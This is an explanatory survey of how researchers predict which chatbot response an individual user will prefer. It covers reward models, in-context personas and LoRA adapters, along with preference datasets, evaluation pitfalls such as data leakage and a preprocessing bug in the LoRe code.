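# Predicting which response a user will choose: reward models, in-context learning and low-rank fine-tuning compared

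## The prediction task and three ways to approach it

In research on AI chatbots, preference prediction is the task of forecasting which of two responses a particular person will choose. The data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a given user picked. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, 87 people judged answers to their own questions. One of them had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to block time to work on it. Response A gave a general plan, with a main session of 90 to 120 minutes at whatever hour the user focuses best, a break, a session for polishing, and a run-through in the evening. Response B used stored notes about the user, including one that said the user works best around noon, and put the main session at 12:00 to 2:00. The task is to predict which response this user chose.

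The user chose A and marked it "much better". Another participant, who asked whether to watch some films in one sitting or over several evenings, made the opposite choice, slightly preferring the response based on personal notes. Across the 291 pairs on which participants had a clear preference, they chose the response with notes 45% of the time. Given the question, the notes and both responses, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted their choices correctly in 58.1% of those pairs. Always predicting the response without notes would have been correct in 55%. Facts about a person are therefore weak evidence of which response that person will choose. The user's history, meaning the preference pairs already collected from that user, is more direct evidence.

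Some pairs need no such evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes one in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, as nearly anyone would, so a forecaster could have predicted the choice without knowing anything about the user. How much knowledge of the user can help depends on the share of pairs that resemble the presentation example rather than this one.

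*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) states the task formally. Each user has a hidden reward function, a rule that assigns every response a number for how much that user values it. Each recorded choice shows only which of two responses has the higher number. The predictor approximates the hidden function from the user's past choices. Researchers test it on other pairs from the same user by counting how often it predicts the response the user chose. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

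Prediction is difficult, according to Ryan and colleagues, because the history is often only 5 to 15 pairs long and a pair does not show why the user made that choice. The user with the presentation, for example, may have disliked the personal notes or may just have wanted the longer checklist, and these two explanations lead to different predictions for the next pair.

### How preference pairs train AI systems

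Developers collect preference pairs mostly to train language models, rather than to predict individuals' choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use the pairs to train a model towards responses that people prefer. Liu and colleagues describe the standard version in three stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate answers that people have written. Good written answers are expensive, though, and for qualities such as tone or creativity there is often no single correct answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

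In the second stage, annotators compare responses, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives a response a numerical score. Engineers often build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a trained language model, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage, because the reward model is imperfect and too much optimization may produce responses that score well because of its flaws.

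Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.4 and B at 1.0. The difference is 0.4, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, and 1/1.67 is about 0.60, so the predicted chance that the user picks A is about 60%. Equal scores give 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Scores of 7.4 and 7.0 would also give about 60%, since the formula uses only the difference.

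Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predicted choice is then the response with the higher score, regardless of whether it leads by 0.4 or by 4.

The score r(A) does not depend on who is choosing, so a model of this kind, called a shared reward model, cannot tell users apart. The best-fitting score difference is about 0.4 whether 60% of users always pick A and 40% always pick B, or every user picks A 60% of the time. A forecaster who knew each user's preferences could predict every choice in the first case, but could not exceed 60% accuracy on average in the second.

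### What pooling loses

Developers have reasons to pool everyone's choices anyway. A company that releases one model to the whole public needs a single training target, and one annotator supplies far too few pairs to train a reward model from scratch. Pooling is also statistically better when people agree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that if all users share the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between them cannot reach a lower error than one that doesn't, and will generally need more examples to do as well.

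Some datasets can't be used to model users separately because they don't record who made each choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public datasets. The oldest, Anthropic's HH, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators but doesn't identify which annotator made each one. New datasets can easily avoid this problem. Barreto and colleagues ask only for an anonymous label showing who made each choice, and data collectors already have that information.

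Critics of pooling object that it treats disagreement as noise. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, criticise the reliance on a "generic" human because it presents the circumstances of particular annotators as universal. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a pooled reward serves an "average user" who may match no real person, and that the users who lose most are those with minority preferences on several things at once, such as formality, detail and tone.

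Some of the best evidence on how much people disagree comes from Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and had them choose among four responses to everyday prompts. Preferences varied widely within every country, but countries differed little on the two broad value dimensions the team measured, so knowing where a user lives would not have helped much in predicting their choice. The team had picked most of the responses by hand to express different values. The survey therefore shows that people disagree when responses differ in this way, but not how often an ordinary pair of responses differs enough for people to disagree.

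Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with pooling users' preferences using a subjective question on which 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can either always give the majority response, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or give each response as often as users prefer it, which leaves every user unhappy about half the time. A shared reward model can therefore correctly predict the choices of at most 51% of users on this question, by always predicting the majority response.

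They then turn the example into a game. A player picks one of two responses, chance draws a user, and the player scores if that user prefers the pick. In a second version the player learns who the user is before picking. Write p for the probability that a given user prefers A, so that p differs from user to user. A player who picks first can do no better than follow the average, and succeeds at a rate of max(average p, 1 − average p). A player who picks second follows each user's own leaning, and the success rate is the average of max(p, 1 − p). The second rate is never lower:

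average of max(p, 1 − p) ≥ max(average p, 1 − average p)

A player who learns the user's identity can always ignore it and make the same pick as before, so the best achievable success rate cannot fall. In the 51%/49% case, if every user always picks their favourite, knowing the user raises success from 51% to 100%. If each user picks their favourite only 80% of the time, it raises success from 50.6% to 80%.

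The two success rates can also be equal. Suppose half of users prefer A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.6. Both players pick A every time and succeed 75% of the time, because knowing the user changes how confident a player should be but not which response to pick. Knowing the user improves the success rate only on pairs where some users are more likely to prefer A and others B. The South African president example is presumably a case where it doesn't help.

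The inequality also assumes that the player knows each user's p exactly. A real predictor has to estimate p from a short history, and a poor estimate can make its predictions less accurate than the pooled guess. Ten choices between two responses have at most 1,024 possible outcomes, so a history of ten can distinguish at most that many kinds of user. The inequality therefore guarantees room for improvement wherever users are divided, but a method may not be able to achieve it. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found no reliable gain from modelling individuals on two datasets of real people's choices.

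Success at this task would also not mean that a system represents a society's disagreements fairly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes the two aims, since a system can predict individual users accurately without covering the range of views in the population.

### Three places to keep knowledge of the user

Whatever a predictor learns from a user's history has to sit somewhere, and the three main approaches differ in where.

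A personalised reward model takes an input representing the user alongside the response. The simplest such input is an identifier, an arbitrary label for each user, which the model learns to associate with what is distinctive about that user's choices. This works for seen users, whose choices were in the training data, but not for unseen users, who arrive after training with only a short history.

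User weights deal with that problem. The model first learns a set of scoring directions from all users' choices together. Each direction is one way in which a response can be better than another. Each user then gets a short list of numbers that set how much each direction counts, and whether it counts for or against a response. The directions have no names, but suppose that one tracked length and another the use of personal details. The user with the presentation might have a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second. For an unseen user, the directions stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. Barreto and colleagues found that about 30 choices were enough for this, although their users were simulated and made choices by following a rule.

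In-context learning adapts a model by putting examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. A general-purpose language model reads several of the user's past pairs, each marked with the response the user chose, then reads the new pair and outputs a prediction. In SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, a language model first proposes explanations for the user's past choices. The method keeps the explanations that help to predict other choices by the same user and condenses them into a written description of the user, called a persona. The persona goes into the prompt with the most informative of the past pairs. Both are text, so a person can read them and another model can use them.

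Gârbacea finds prompts appealing where storing separate parameters for every user is impractical, but she expects two drawbacks. A long history has to be summarised to fit in the prompt, which loses information, and a prompt may steer a model's surface behaviour more easily than its underlying reasoning.

The last place is an adapter. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and fine-tuning a whole model for each user would require a full copy per person. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing the original parameters and learning a small correction to them. An adapter is the set of corrections learned from one body of data. The simplest example is the system in *Small Is Enough* (2026), although its task is to rewrite AI-edited text in a user's own style. All users share the same base model, and the system trains and stores only an adapter for each user.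 *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes a method, OPPU, that also fits one adapter per user and reuses it for all of that user's later queries.

LoRA is a way of training a model, and an adapter can belong to one user, a group or everyone. Ryan and colleagues also used low-rank adapters to train a shared, unpersonalised reward model on many users' pairs.

Some methods combine these approaches. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) uses one set of LoRA corrections for all users. A separate component takes a few of a user's interactions and infers a short list of numbers that rescales those corrections. This is close to putting user weights inside an adapter, and a new user needs no further training. Ryan and colleagues also fed their written personas to a fine-tuned reward model.

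In practice, the approaches differ in how much a short history can change their predictions. A few dozen user weights can only recombine directions learned from other people's choices, so they may not be able to capture a very unusual taste. A prompt relies on what the language model has already learned about which tastes tend to go together. A private adapter has the most freedom and could in principle learn a taste that nobody else shares, but it has far more parameters to fit from the same 5 to 15 pairs.

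## Preference datasets and how accuracy is measured

Published accuracies for preference prediction range from barely above 50% to well above 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in data and scoring. Simulated users are easier to predict than people, and researchers differ in which response pairs they keep and how they split training and test data.

### The datasets

PRISM is probably the most widely used dataset for tests on real people. At the end of 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, and asked each to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position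 as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at each later turn. These tended to be similar, so the scores in later turns are closer together.

Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same responses. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) could not use the original choices because its method needs several users per prompt. It used an expanded version of PRISM in which language models act as the judges. A result labelled "PRISM" may therefore be based on simulated choices.

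Community Alignment fills this gap. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (a separate group from the 15,000 people in their survey) to pick the best of four responses. At least ten annotators judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. When the team sampled four responses from a model in the ordinary way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no response that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first, so users who would have preferred such a response couldn't show it. For Community Alignment, they instead asked one model to write responses that represent diverse values. In the opening turn, annotators chose among three of these and one ordinary response.

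In Reddit TL;DR, annotators read a Reddit post and pick the better of two summaries. The dataset has few annotators, but they made thousands of choices each on average. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the 40 annotators with at least 50 choices, who averaged about 3,750. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses only the five who made the most choices. The task is narrow, and personal taste probably matters less in judging summaries than in judging answers about religion or abortion.

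Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and pick the better answer. Its dataset has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, an average of about two and a half each, which is too few to learn a user's preferences from. Ryan and colleagues therefore extracted the users with longer histories from this dataset and from PRISM, and released the result as a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench, which *P-GenRM* (2026) has since reused.

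The other datasets use simulated users. In P-SOUPS, each user prefers one of two opposite kinds of response, which differ in expertise, informativeness or style. PersonalLLM uses existing reward models as users and blends their scores to create any number of additional users. UF-P is built from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses on several qualities. Each UF-P user prefers the response rated higher on one of those qualities, such as honesty.

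| Dataset | Who chose | Users | Choices per user | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Crowdworkers | 1,500 | Median 19 turns rated | Their own, many on values or controversies |
| Community Alignment | Hired annotators | 3,603 | Median 67 choices among four | Some fixed, some their own |
| Reddit TL;DR | Hired annotators | 40 (Cai and colleagues) or 5 (Dong and colleagues) | About 3,750 pairs for the 40 | Reddit posts to summarise |
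| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena part | Website visitors | 131 | Median 7 pairs | Their own |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM part | PRISM participants | 723 | Median 22 pairs | As in PRISM |
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with assigned tastes | 6 | As many as researchers generate | General requests |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 8, or any number by blending | As many as researchers generate | General requests |
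| UF-P | Simulated users who each favour one rated quality | 2 or 4 | As many as researchers generate | General requests |

### Turning ratings into pairs

Suppose a PRISM participant scores four answers to their opening message 80, 62, 58 and 20. Comparing every answer with every other gives six preference pairs, and Ryan and colleagues use all six. Each later turn has two answers and gives one pair, so a three-turn conversation yields eight pairs, six of them from the opening message. Community Alignment records only the favourite of four answers, which gives three pairs (the favourite against each of the others) and leaves the order of the other three unknown.

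The pair scored 62 and 58 is close to a tie. The participant may have meant nothing by the difference and might reverse it the next day. Ryan and colleagues drop pairs whose scores differ by less than 10%. *PEARL* (2026), which studies users whose preferences change over time, filters PRISM much more strictly. It keeps only turns with four answers in which the best and worst scores differ by more than about 30 points, which leaves 5,011 of 27,151 turns, or 18.5%. Most of the loss comes from requiring four answers. Only opening turns have four, and the 8,011 conversations have at most one such turn each, so this requirement alone removes about 70% of the data. At least five in eight of the remaining turns meet the score requirement.

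Researchers also drop pairs that are too easy, like the one about the South African president. Both kinds of filtering change the score even when the predictor stays the same. Suppose a predictor is tested on 1,000 pairs and gets 50% of 200 near-ties right, 90% of 300 easy pairs, and 60% of the other 500. Its accuracy is 67%. Without the near-ties it is 71%, without the easy pairs 57%, and without either 60%. Two papers that report 71% and 57% on the same dataset may have tested equally good predictors.

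PersonalRewardBench applies three filters after turning ratings into pairs. The first keeps users with at least five pairs, which removes more than 10,000 Chatbot Arena users. The second keeps a query only if GPT-4o-mini judges that reasonable users could disagree about how to answer it. This matters for Chatbot Arena because many visitors come to test the models, and software errors are among the most common topics. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the researchers' own labels 83% of the time. The third has five language models judge each pair in both orders and drops the pair if all five agree. Ryan and colleagues reason that on such a pair either the better answer is obvious or the user made a nonsensical choice, by accident or on purpose. The filters leave 1,338 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 16,705 from PRISM.

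The third filter probably makes language models look worse at this task than they are. One of the five judges, Llama-3.3-70B, was also one of the models Ryan and colleagues tested. The filter removed the pairs on which Llama agreed with four other strong models, and Llama would have got most of those right. On the remaining pairs, without any information about the user, it scored 56.7% for Chatbot Arena and 54.4% for PRISM. A shared reward model built on the same Llama model and fine-tuned on the unfiltered training data scored 71.5% and 63.5%. The gap is presumably due partly to what the reward model learned from thousands of pairs and partly to the filter.

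*PEBS* (2026) fine-tuned a shared 7-billion-parameter reward model on PRISM pairs from nearly all participants, and the model scored 64.0% on people whose choices it had not trained on. Ryan and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% on the filtered pairs. The two tests differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but the results don't suggest that the filters lower a fine-tuned reward model's accuracy much. A comparison on PersonalRewardBench between a prompted language model and a fine-tuned reward model may therefore favour the reward model.

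### Pairwise accuracy, seen users and unseen users

The usual score for this task is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs (pairs the predictor did not learn from) in which the predicted response is the one the user chose. With many users, researchers can either pool everyone's pairs and compute one share, or compute each user's accuracy and average the results. In the PRISM data that Eldagla and colleagues used, the number of held-out pairs per user ranges from 8 to 32. Suppose the predictor gets 6 of 8 pairs right for one user and 16 of 32 for another. Pooling the pairs gives 22 out of 40, or 55%, while averaging by user gives the mean of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%.

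Cai and colleagues average accuracy over users, so each person has the same weight however much they talked to the chatbot. This seems to suit the aim of serving individuals better than averaging over pairs. However, someone with eight test pairs, whose accuracy is mostly luck, counts as much as someone with 32. Averaging over pairs gives talkative users more weight, so a method that does well only for them will look better than it should.

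Accuracy also depends on whether the model was trained on other choices by the same user. In a typical procedure, Cai and colleagues randomly split 1,287 PRISM users into seen and unseen halves, then split each user's data into training and test halves. They train the model on the seen users' training halves, and use an unseen user's training half only to adapt the trained model to that user. They score both groups on their test halves and repeat the procedure 20 times with different random splits. On Reddit TL;DR, where each annotator has made thousands of choices, they use only 100 or 150 training pairs per seen user and 50 per unseen user, to imitate the short histories of real products.

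Under a stricter definition of "unseen", *PEBS* held out 278 people entirely and scored its shared reward model on their 5,402 pairs without giving the model any of their history. This measures how well the average taste of 1,113 people predicts strangers' choices. The resulting accuracy is a useful baseline for personalisation because a product can achieve it on a new user's first day.

Some methods train on a user's history, while others take it as input when they make the prediction. Comparing them is unfair if one method is given ten pairs from a seen user and another never had access to them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) deals with this by adding those pairs to the training data of every method it compares against.

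### Splitting by prompt or conversation

Test pairs must be new to the predictor, and holding out random pairs does not ensure this. For example, the participant described earlier scored four answers 80, 62, 58 and 20. If the training data contains the pairs 80 against 62 and 62 against 20, and the test data contains 80 against 20, the predictor can infer the test answer from the two training pairs without having learned anything about the user's taste.

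Leakage from training to test data does more damage when several users judge the same responses, as in simulated datasets. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a trained model could then memorise which response wins for each prompt. An untrained baseline would gain nothing, so the effect of the leak would look like a benefit of training. For their simulated users, they hold out whole prompts and all their responses. For Community Alignment, they hold out whole conversation turns, 20% for testing and another 20% for choosing settings such as the learning rate.

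Splitting by turn may still leak a little information in long conversations. PRISM conversations continue with the model that won the opening turn, so the context for the second turn normally includes the winning answer to the first. If the second turn is in the training set and the first is in the test set, the predictor has usually trained on text that contains the test answer. Keeping each conversation within a single split avoids this. Ryan and colleagues do so, and also order each user's conversations by time, using the first half as history, the next 20% for tuning and the last 30% for testing. This is closest to real use, where a system predicts later choices from earlier ones.

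However the data is split, a language model may have been trained on the test examples before the experiment began. Ryan and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025, predicted 68.1% of the Chatbot Arena choices with no history, but only 56.5% of the PRISM choices. They suggest that Google may have tuned the model on the public Chatbot Arena data, in which case part of its score on that dataset comes from memorization.

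### How far chance can move the score

If a predictor's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent pairs, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Eldagla and colleagues' PRISM users have a median of 15 held-out pairs. At 60% accuracy, the standard error for a user with 15 pairs is √(0.24 / 15), or about 12.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 35% to 85%. That is too few pairs to tell whether a method works for an individual user. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 600 test pairs. The busier Reddit TL;DR annotators have that many, but PRISM participants do not.

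Short tests also make a method appear to fail for some users. If a method had a 60% chance of predicting each choice correctly and every user had 15 test pairs, the least accurate tenth of users would still average only about 37% through bad luck alone, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A low score for the "worst 10% of users" is therefore weak evidence that a method fails for some kind of person, unless the researchers compare it with the score that luck alone would produce.

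Accuracy across all users can be measured more precisely. PRISM's held-out set in Eldagla and colleagues' study has 15,754 pairs, for which the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. The formula treats the pairs as independent, but some users are easier to predict than others, and pairs from one opening turn share the same answers. A common correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of pairs per user and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly correct predictions cluster within users. With m = 15 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the standard error grows to about 0.6 points, which is still small enough to detect a two-point gain on PRISM but not a half-point gain.

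PersonalRewardBench is smaller, and Ryan and colleagues give 95% intervals of about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.2 points on PRISM for prompted models. Each interval describes one method, so overlapping intervals don't show that two methods are equally good. Comparing two methods on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs on which their predictions differ affect the difference in accuracy. If two methods agree on 90% of 15,754 pairs, that difference has a standard error of about 0.25 points, before any correction for clustering.

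Training also adds randomness. Eldagla and colleagues found that changing only the random starting values of their model moved its accuracy on the tuning data by about 3 points, while changing the settings they were tuning moved it by about 0.1. If they had not started every run from the same values, the differences between runs would have come mostly from the starting values rather than the settings. A paper that trains each method once and reports a gain of 2 points may likewise have measured only the effect of different starting values.

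### How much users disagree

Knowing how much a dataset's users disagree is useful before testing any method. Dong and colleagues measure this in two ways. First, they measure the share of pairs that are contested, meaning at least one user departs from the others, and the share that are strongly contested, meaning at least 30% of users go against the majority. Second, they measure how often each user agrees with the majority vote, which is the accuracy of predicting that this user will always choose what most users chose. They call a user a minority user if this figure is below 50%.

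| Dataset | Contested pairs | Strongly contested pairs | Users' agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 0.33 to 0.93 |

A shared reward model can do no better than predict the majority's choice every time, so its accuracy for each user is limited by how often that user agrees with the majority. On P-SOUPS, a perfect shared model would be right only 51% to 59% of the time for each user, while a perfect personalised model could reach 100% because the simulated users never contradict themselves. On Reddit TL;DR, a perfect shared model would reach 81% to 87%, so personalisation could add at most 13 to 19 percentage points, and less in practice because people are not fully consistent. In PersonalLLM, most users tend to agree with the majority, but at least one is a minority user.

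Users in P-SOUPS disagree almost totally because the dataset's makers gave them opposite tastes. Dong and colleagues call this disagreement an artefact of the design and warn that results on P-SOUPS may not carry over to real applications. A 30-point gain there shows that a method can distinguish opposite tastes, which is much easier than distinguishing two people who agree on most things.

Both measures also depend on how many users vote. Passing the 30% mark takes two dissenters among the five Reddit TL;DR annotators but three among PersonalLLM's eight reward models, so the 27% and 16% in the table are not quite comparable. Agreement is also higher in small groups if each user's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing by coin toss would each agree with the majority 69% of the time. The Reddit TL;DR figures are well above that, but they exceed chance by less than a comparison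 with 50% suggests.

Neither measure can be computed directly for PRISM, because both need several people to judge the same pair. PRISM may also understate how much its participants disagree. Zhang and colleagues had a language model choose between responses to PRISM's prompts, always picking the one closer to a particular value, such as tradition, and then trained chatbots on these choices. Chatbots trained with PRISM's original responses moved towards the value little more often than chance, while those trained with deliberately varied responses did so in around 70% to 90% of comparisons. The simulated judge was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the responses. A method may therefore find no personal preferences in PRISM because the responses gave participants little to choose between. This cannot fully explain Eldagla and colleagues' negative result, however, since they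 found no reliable gain on Community Alignment either.

### Checking that a gain is personal

A model fitted to one user's choices learns what that user likes and also what nearly everyone likes, such as correct answers to factual questions. If it beats an off-the-shelf reward model, either could be the reason. Eldagla and colleagues separate the two by scoring each user's held-out pairs with the model fitted to that user, a single model fitted to the whole population, and the model fitted to another user picked at random.

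A personalised model is useful only if it predicts the user's choices more accurately than both a stranger's model and a population model. Suppose the user's own model scores 66%. If a stranger's model also scores 66% on that user's choices, whatever the models learned is common to both people. If the stranger's model scores 60%, the user's own model has captured something personal. But a population model learns from far more data, and if it scores 67%, the system would do better to ignore the user's identity.

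Eldagla and colleagues first tried the controls on simulated users, where they knew the right answer. They gave 60 simulated users different tastes, strong enough that at least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct response pairs. On one split, the population model scored 52.2%, hardly better than guessing. The user's own model scored 91.1%, and a random other user's model scored about 57.7%. On PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own model and another user's scored about the same.

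A gap of zero could mean that people's tastes are too alike to matter on these pairs, or that the method can't find the differences from so few choices. To test the second explanation, the team planted an artificial preference in PRISM's data. They divided the users into two groups with opposite preferences and altered the numerical representations of the responses so that each user's choices followed their group's preference. With 15 pairs per user, a user's own model scored 88% and the population model 57%, so 15 pairs are enough for this method to find a strong, simple preference. Real tastes are probably weaker and more varied, and the team accepts that the experiment does not rule out such preferences.

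### The LoRe preprocessing fault

A small error in preparing data can make a method look successful, as happened with LoRe, a 2025 method that predicts choices with user weights. Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released by LoRe's developers to compare it with their own method, and found a fault in how the code prepared PRISM's responses. It stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, which the programming language Python prints with square brackets, quotation marks and commas. The reward model's input therefore contained this extra punctuation for every rejected response and for none of the chosen ones.

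A predictor trained on such data can simply pick the response without the brackets instead of learning anyone's preferences. Held-out pairs do not expose the problem, because the same code added brackets to them too. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, which is what the underlying reward model achieves on PRISM without any training on the dataset. They also discarded the 151 turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected response. The original code had given the model an empty pair of brackets in place of the missing response.

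The 98% figure should have raised suspicion, because people do not repeat their own choices that reliably. The control with another user's model would also have revealed the fault, because the brackets mark the rejected response for every user. The other user's model would have scored about 98% too, so the personal gain would have been zero. On the faulty data, Eldagla and colleagues also saw all of LoRe's scoring directions converge on the one that detects the brackets.

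The team corrected a second error in the same code. LoRe's training can keep the scoring directions close to that of an existing reward model. The code was meant to read that direction from the model's final scoring layer, but it read part of an unrelated internal layer. As a result, anyone who used the code to evaluate the existing reward model as a baseline was evaluating an arbitrary direction.

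It is less clear how much the formatting fault explains LoRe's published results. Its developers reported 71.0% on PRISM for both seen and unseen users, against 62.5% overall for a shared reward model, using fewer than four training examples per user on average. Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with the developers, say the fault affected the published numbers. But 71% is far below 98%, and a shared reward model trained on the same faulty data should have learned to detect the brackets just as easily. Presumably the published experiments and the released code differed in some way that neither team has described.

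An independent rerun gives a better idea of LoRe's accuracy. Cai and colleagues selected and split PRISM users by the same procedure, though they do not say whether they used the released preprocessing code. LoRe scored 63.0%, 8 points below the published figure, and a shared reward model scored 64.4%. This put LoRe 1.4 points behind the shared model, compared with 8.5 points ahead in the published results.

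## Reward models, shared and with user weights

Researchers call the trained language model inside a reward model its backbone. The backbone processes the prompt and one response together and turns them into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text (1,024 numbers in the baseline model of Barreto and colleagues). A scoring head then multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

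r(x, y) = v · e(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, e(x, y) the embedding and v the head's weights. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The model scores the other response separately, in the same way.

In training, each preference pair contributes a loss, which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

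If the chosen response scores 0.4 higher than the other, the model gave it a 60% chance of being chosen and the loss is 0.51. If it scores 0.4 lower, the chance was 40% and the loss is 0.91. Training lowers the average loss in many small steps. Each pair changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the response the user rejected, so a pair predicted correctly with 99% confidence has almost no effect compared with a confident mistake.

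Engineers can train the backbone and the head together, or freeze the backbone and train only the head. Freezing takes much less compute because they can calculate each embedding once and store it.

### What a shared model learns when users disagree

When many users judge the same pair, the best-fitting score difference reproduces the vote share, as in the earlier 60% example. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model fitted this way fits minority users worst. Suppose 70% of users always choose the longer of two summaries and 30% always choose the shorter. The model predicts the longer one with 70% probability, which is off by 30 percentage points for a majority user and 70 for a minority user. If the majority grows to 90%, the errors become 10 and 90 points, so the model fits minority users worse as their share shrinks.

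A reward model's scores can always match the vote shares if each response appears in only one pair, but a single set of scores may be unable to match every vote share when users compare several responses to the same prompt. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the model then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that averages how often each response beats the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons and scores that can take any value.

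Borda count can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of users rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others for 60% of users, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A for 40% of users and C for all users, so its average is 70%. The shared model therefore scores B above A, which wrongly predicts the choice between them for 60% of users. A trained shared model may be less accurate than always predicting the majority's choice.

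Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to give that information a lower score, even though the few students who need it would benefit greatly from it.

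The same team proposes predicting a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range means that users probably disagree about the response, but it doesn't show which users like it. Predicting an individual's choice therefore requires some information about that individual.

### Identifiers, embeddings and inferred variables

The simplest way to supply that information is with the identifier described earlier, a label such as "user 17". Dong and colleagues use the term "conditional reward model" for a model trained as before but with this label in front of the prompt. The label cannot help with users who were not in the training data.

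Li and colleagues replace the label with a learned user embedding, which the model receives ahead of the prompt as if it were a few extra words. The embedding is the sum of a generic part, shared by everyone, and a personal offset. Training uses every pair twice, once with the user's full embedding and once with only the generic part:

loss = α × (loss with the user's embedding) + (1 − α) × (loss with the generic embedding)

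Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their tests on simulated users. The user-agnostic second term trains the generic embedding to predict choices without information about who made them, so the model can use that embedding for unseen users. Li and colleagues built the method to train chatbots directly on preference pairs, and Dong and colleagues rewrote it as a loss for reward models. A developer could also fit an offset for an unseen user from a short history, but every training step would have to run through the whole backbone.

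Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoid training anything for a new user. Their method adds a second network, the encoder, which takes several of the user's past pairs and produces a probability distribution over a latent variable z, a list of numbers that stands for whatever the model needs to know about the user. The reward model draws a value of z from this distribution, joins it to the response's embedding and computes a score. Training maximises

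average log-probability of the user's choices given z − distance of the distribution of z from a fixed prior

The first term favours values of z that help predict what the user chose. The second penalises the encoder for moving far from the prior, the distribution it would use without any history, which discourages it from assigning an arbitrary code to every history. The encoder produces a distribution over z rather than a single value because a few choices may fit several kinds of user.

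Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users from UF-P, after removing pairs on which all users agreed. With two users, a version built on Llama-2-7B predicted 76.4% of choices, compared with 47.2% for a shared reward model. With four users and the much smaller GPT-2, the accuracies were 61.5% and 53.5%. However, the encoder had trained on the same two or four users, so it only had to tell them apart. Barreto and colleagues point out that these tests did not cover unseen users. They repeated the four-user test as closely as they could with user weights, a simpler method, and scored 61.6%.

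### User weights on shared scoring directions

User weights give the scoring head several outputs instead of one. Each output is a scoring direction shared by all users, and each user's weights combine them:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

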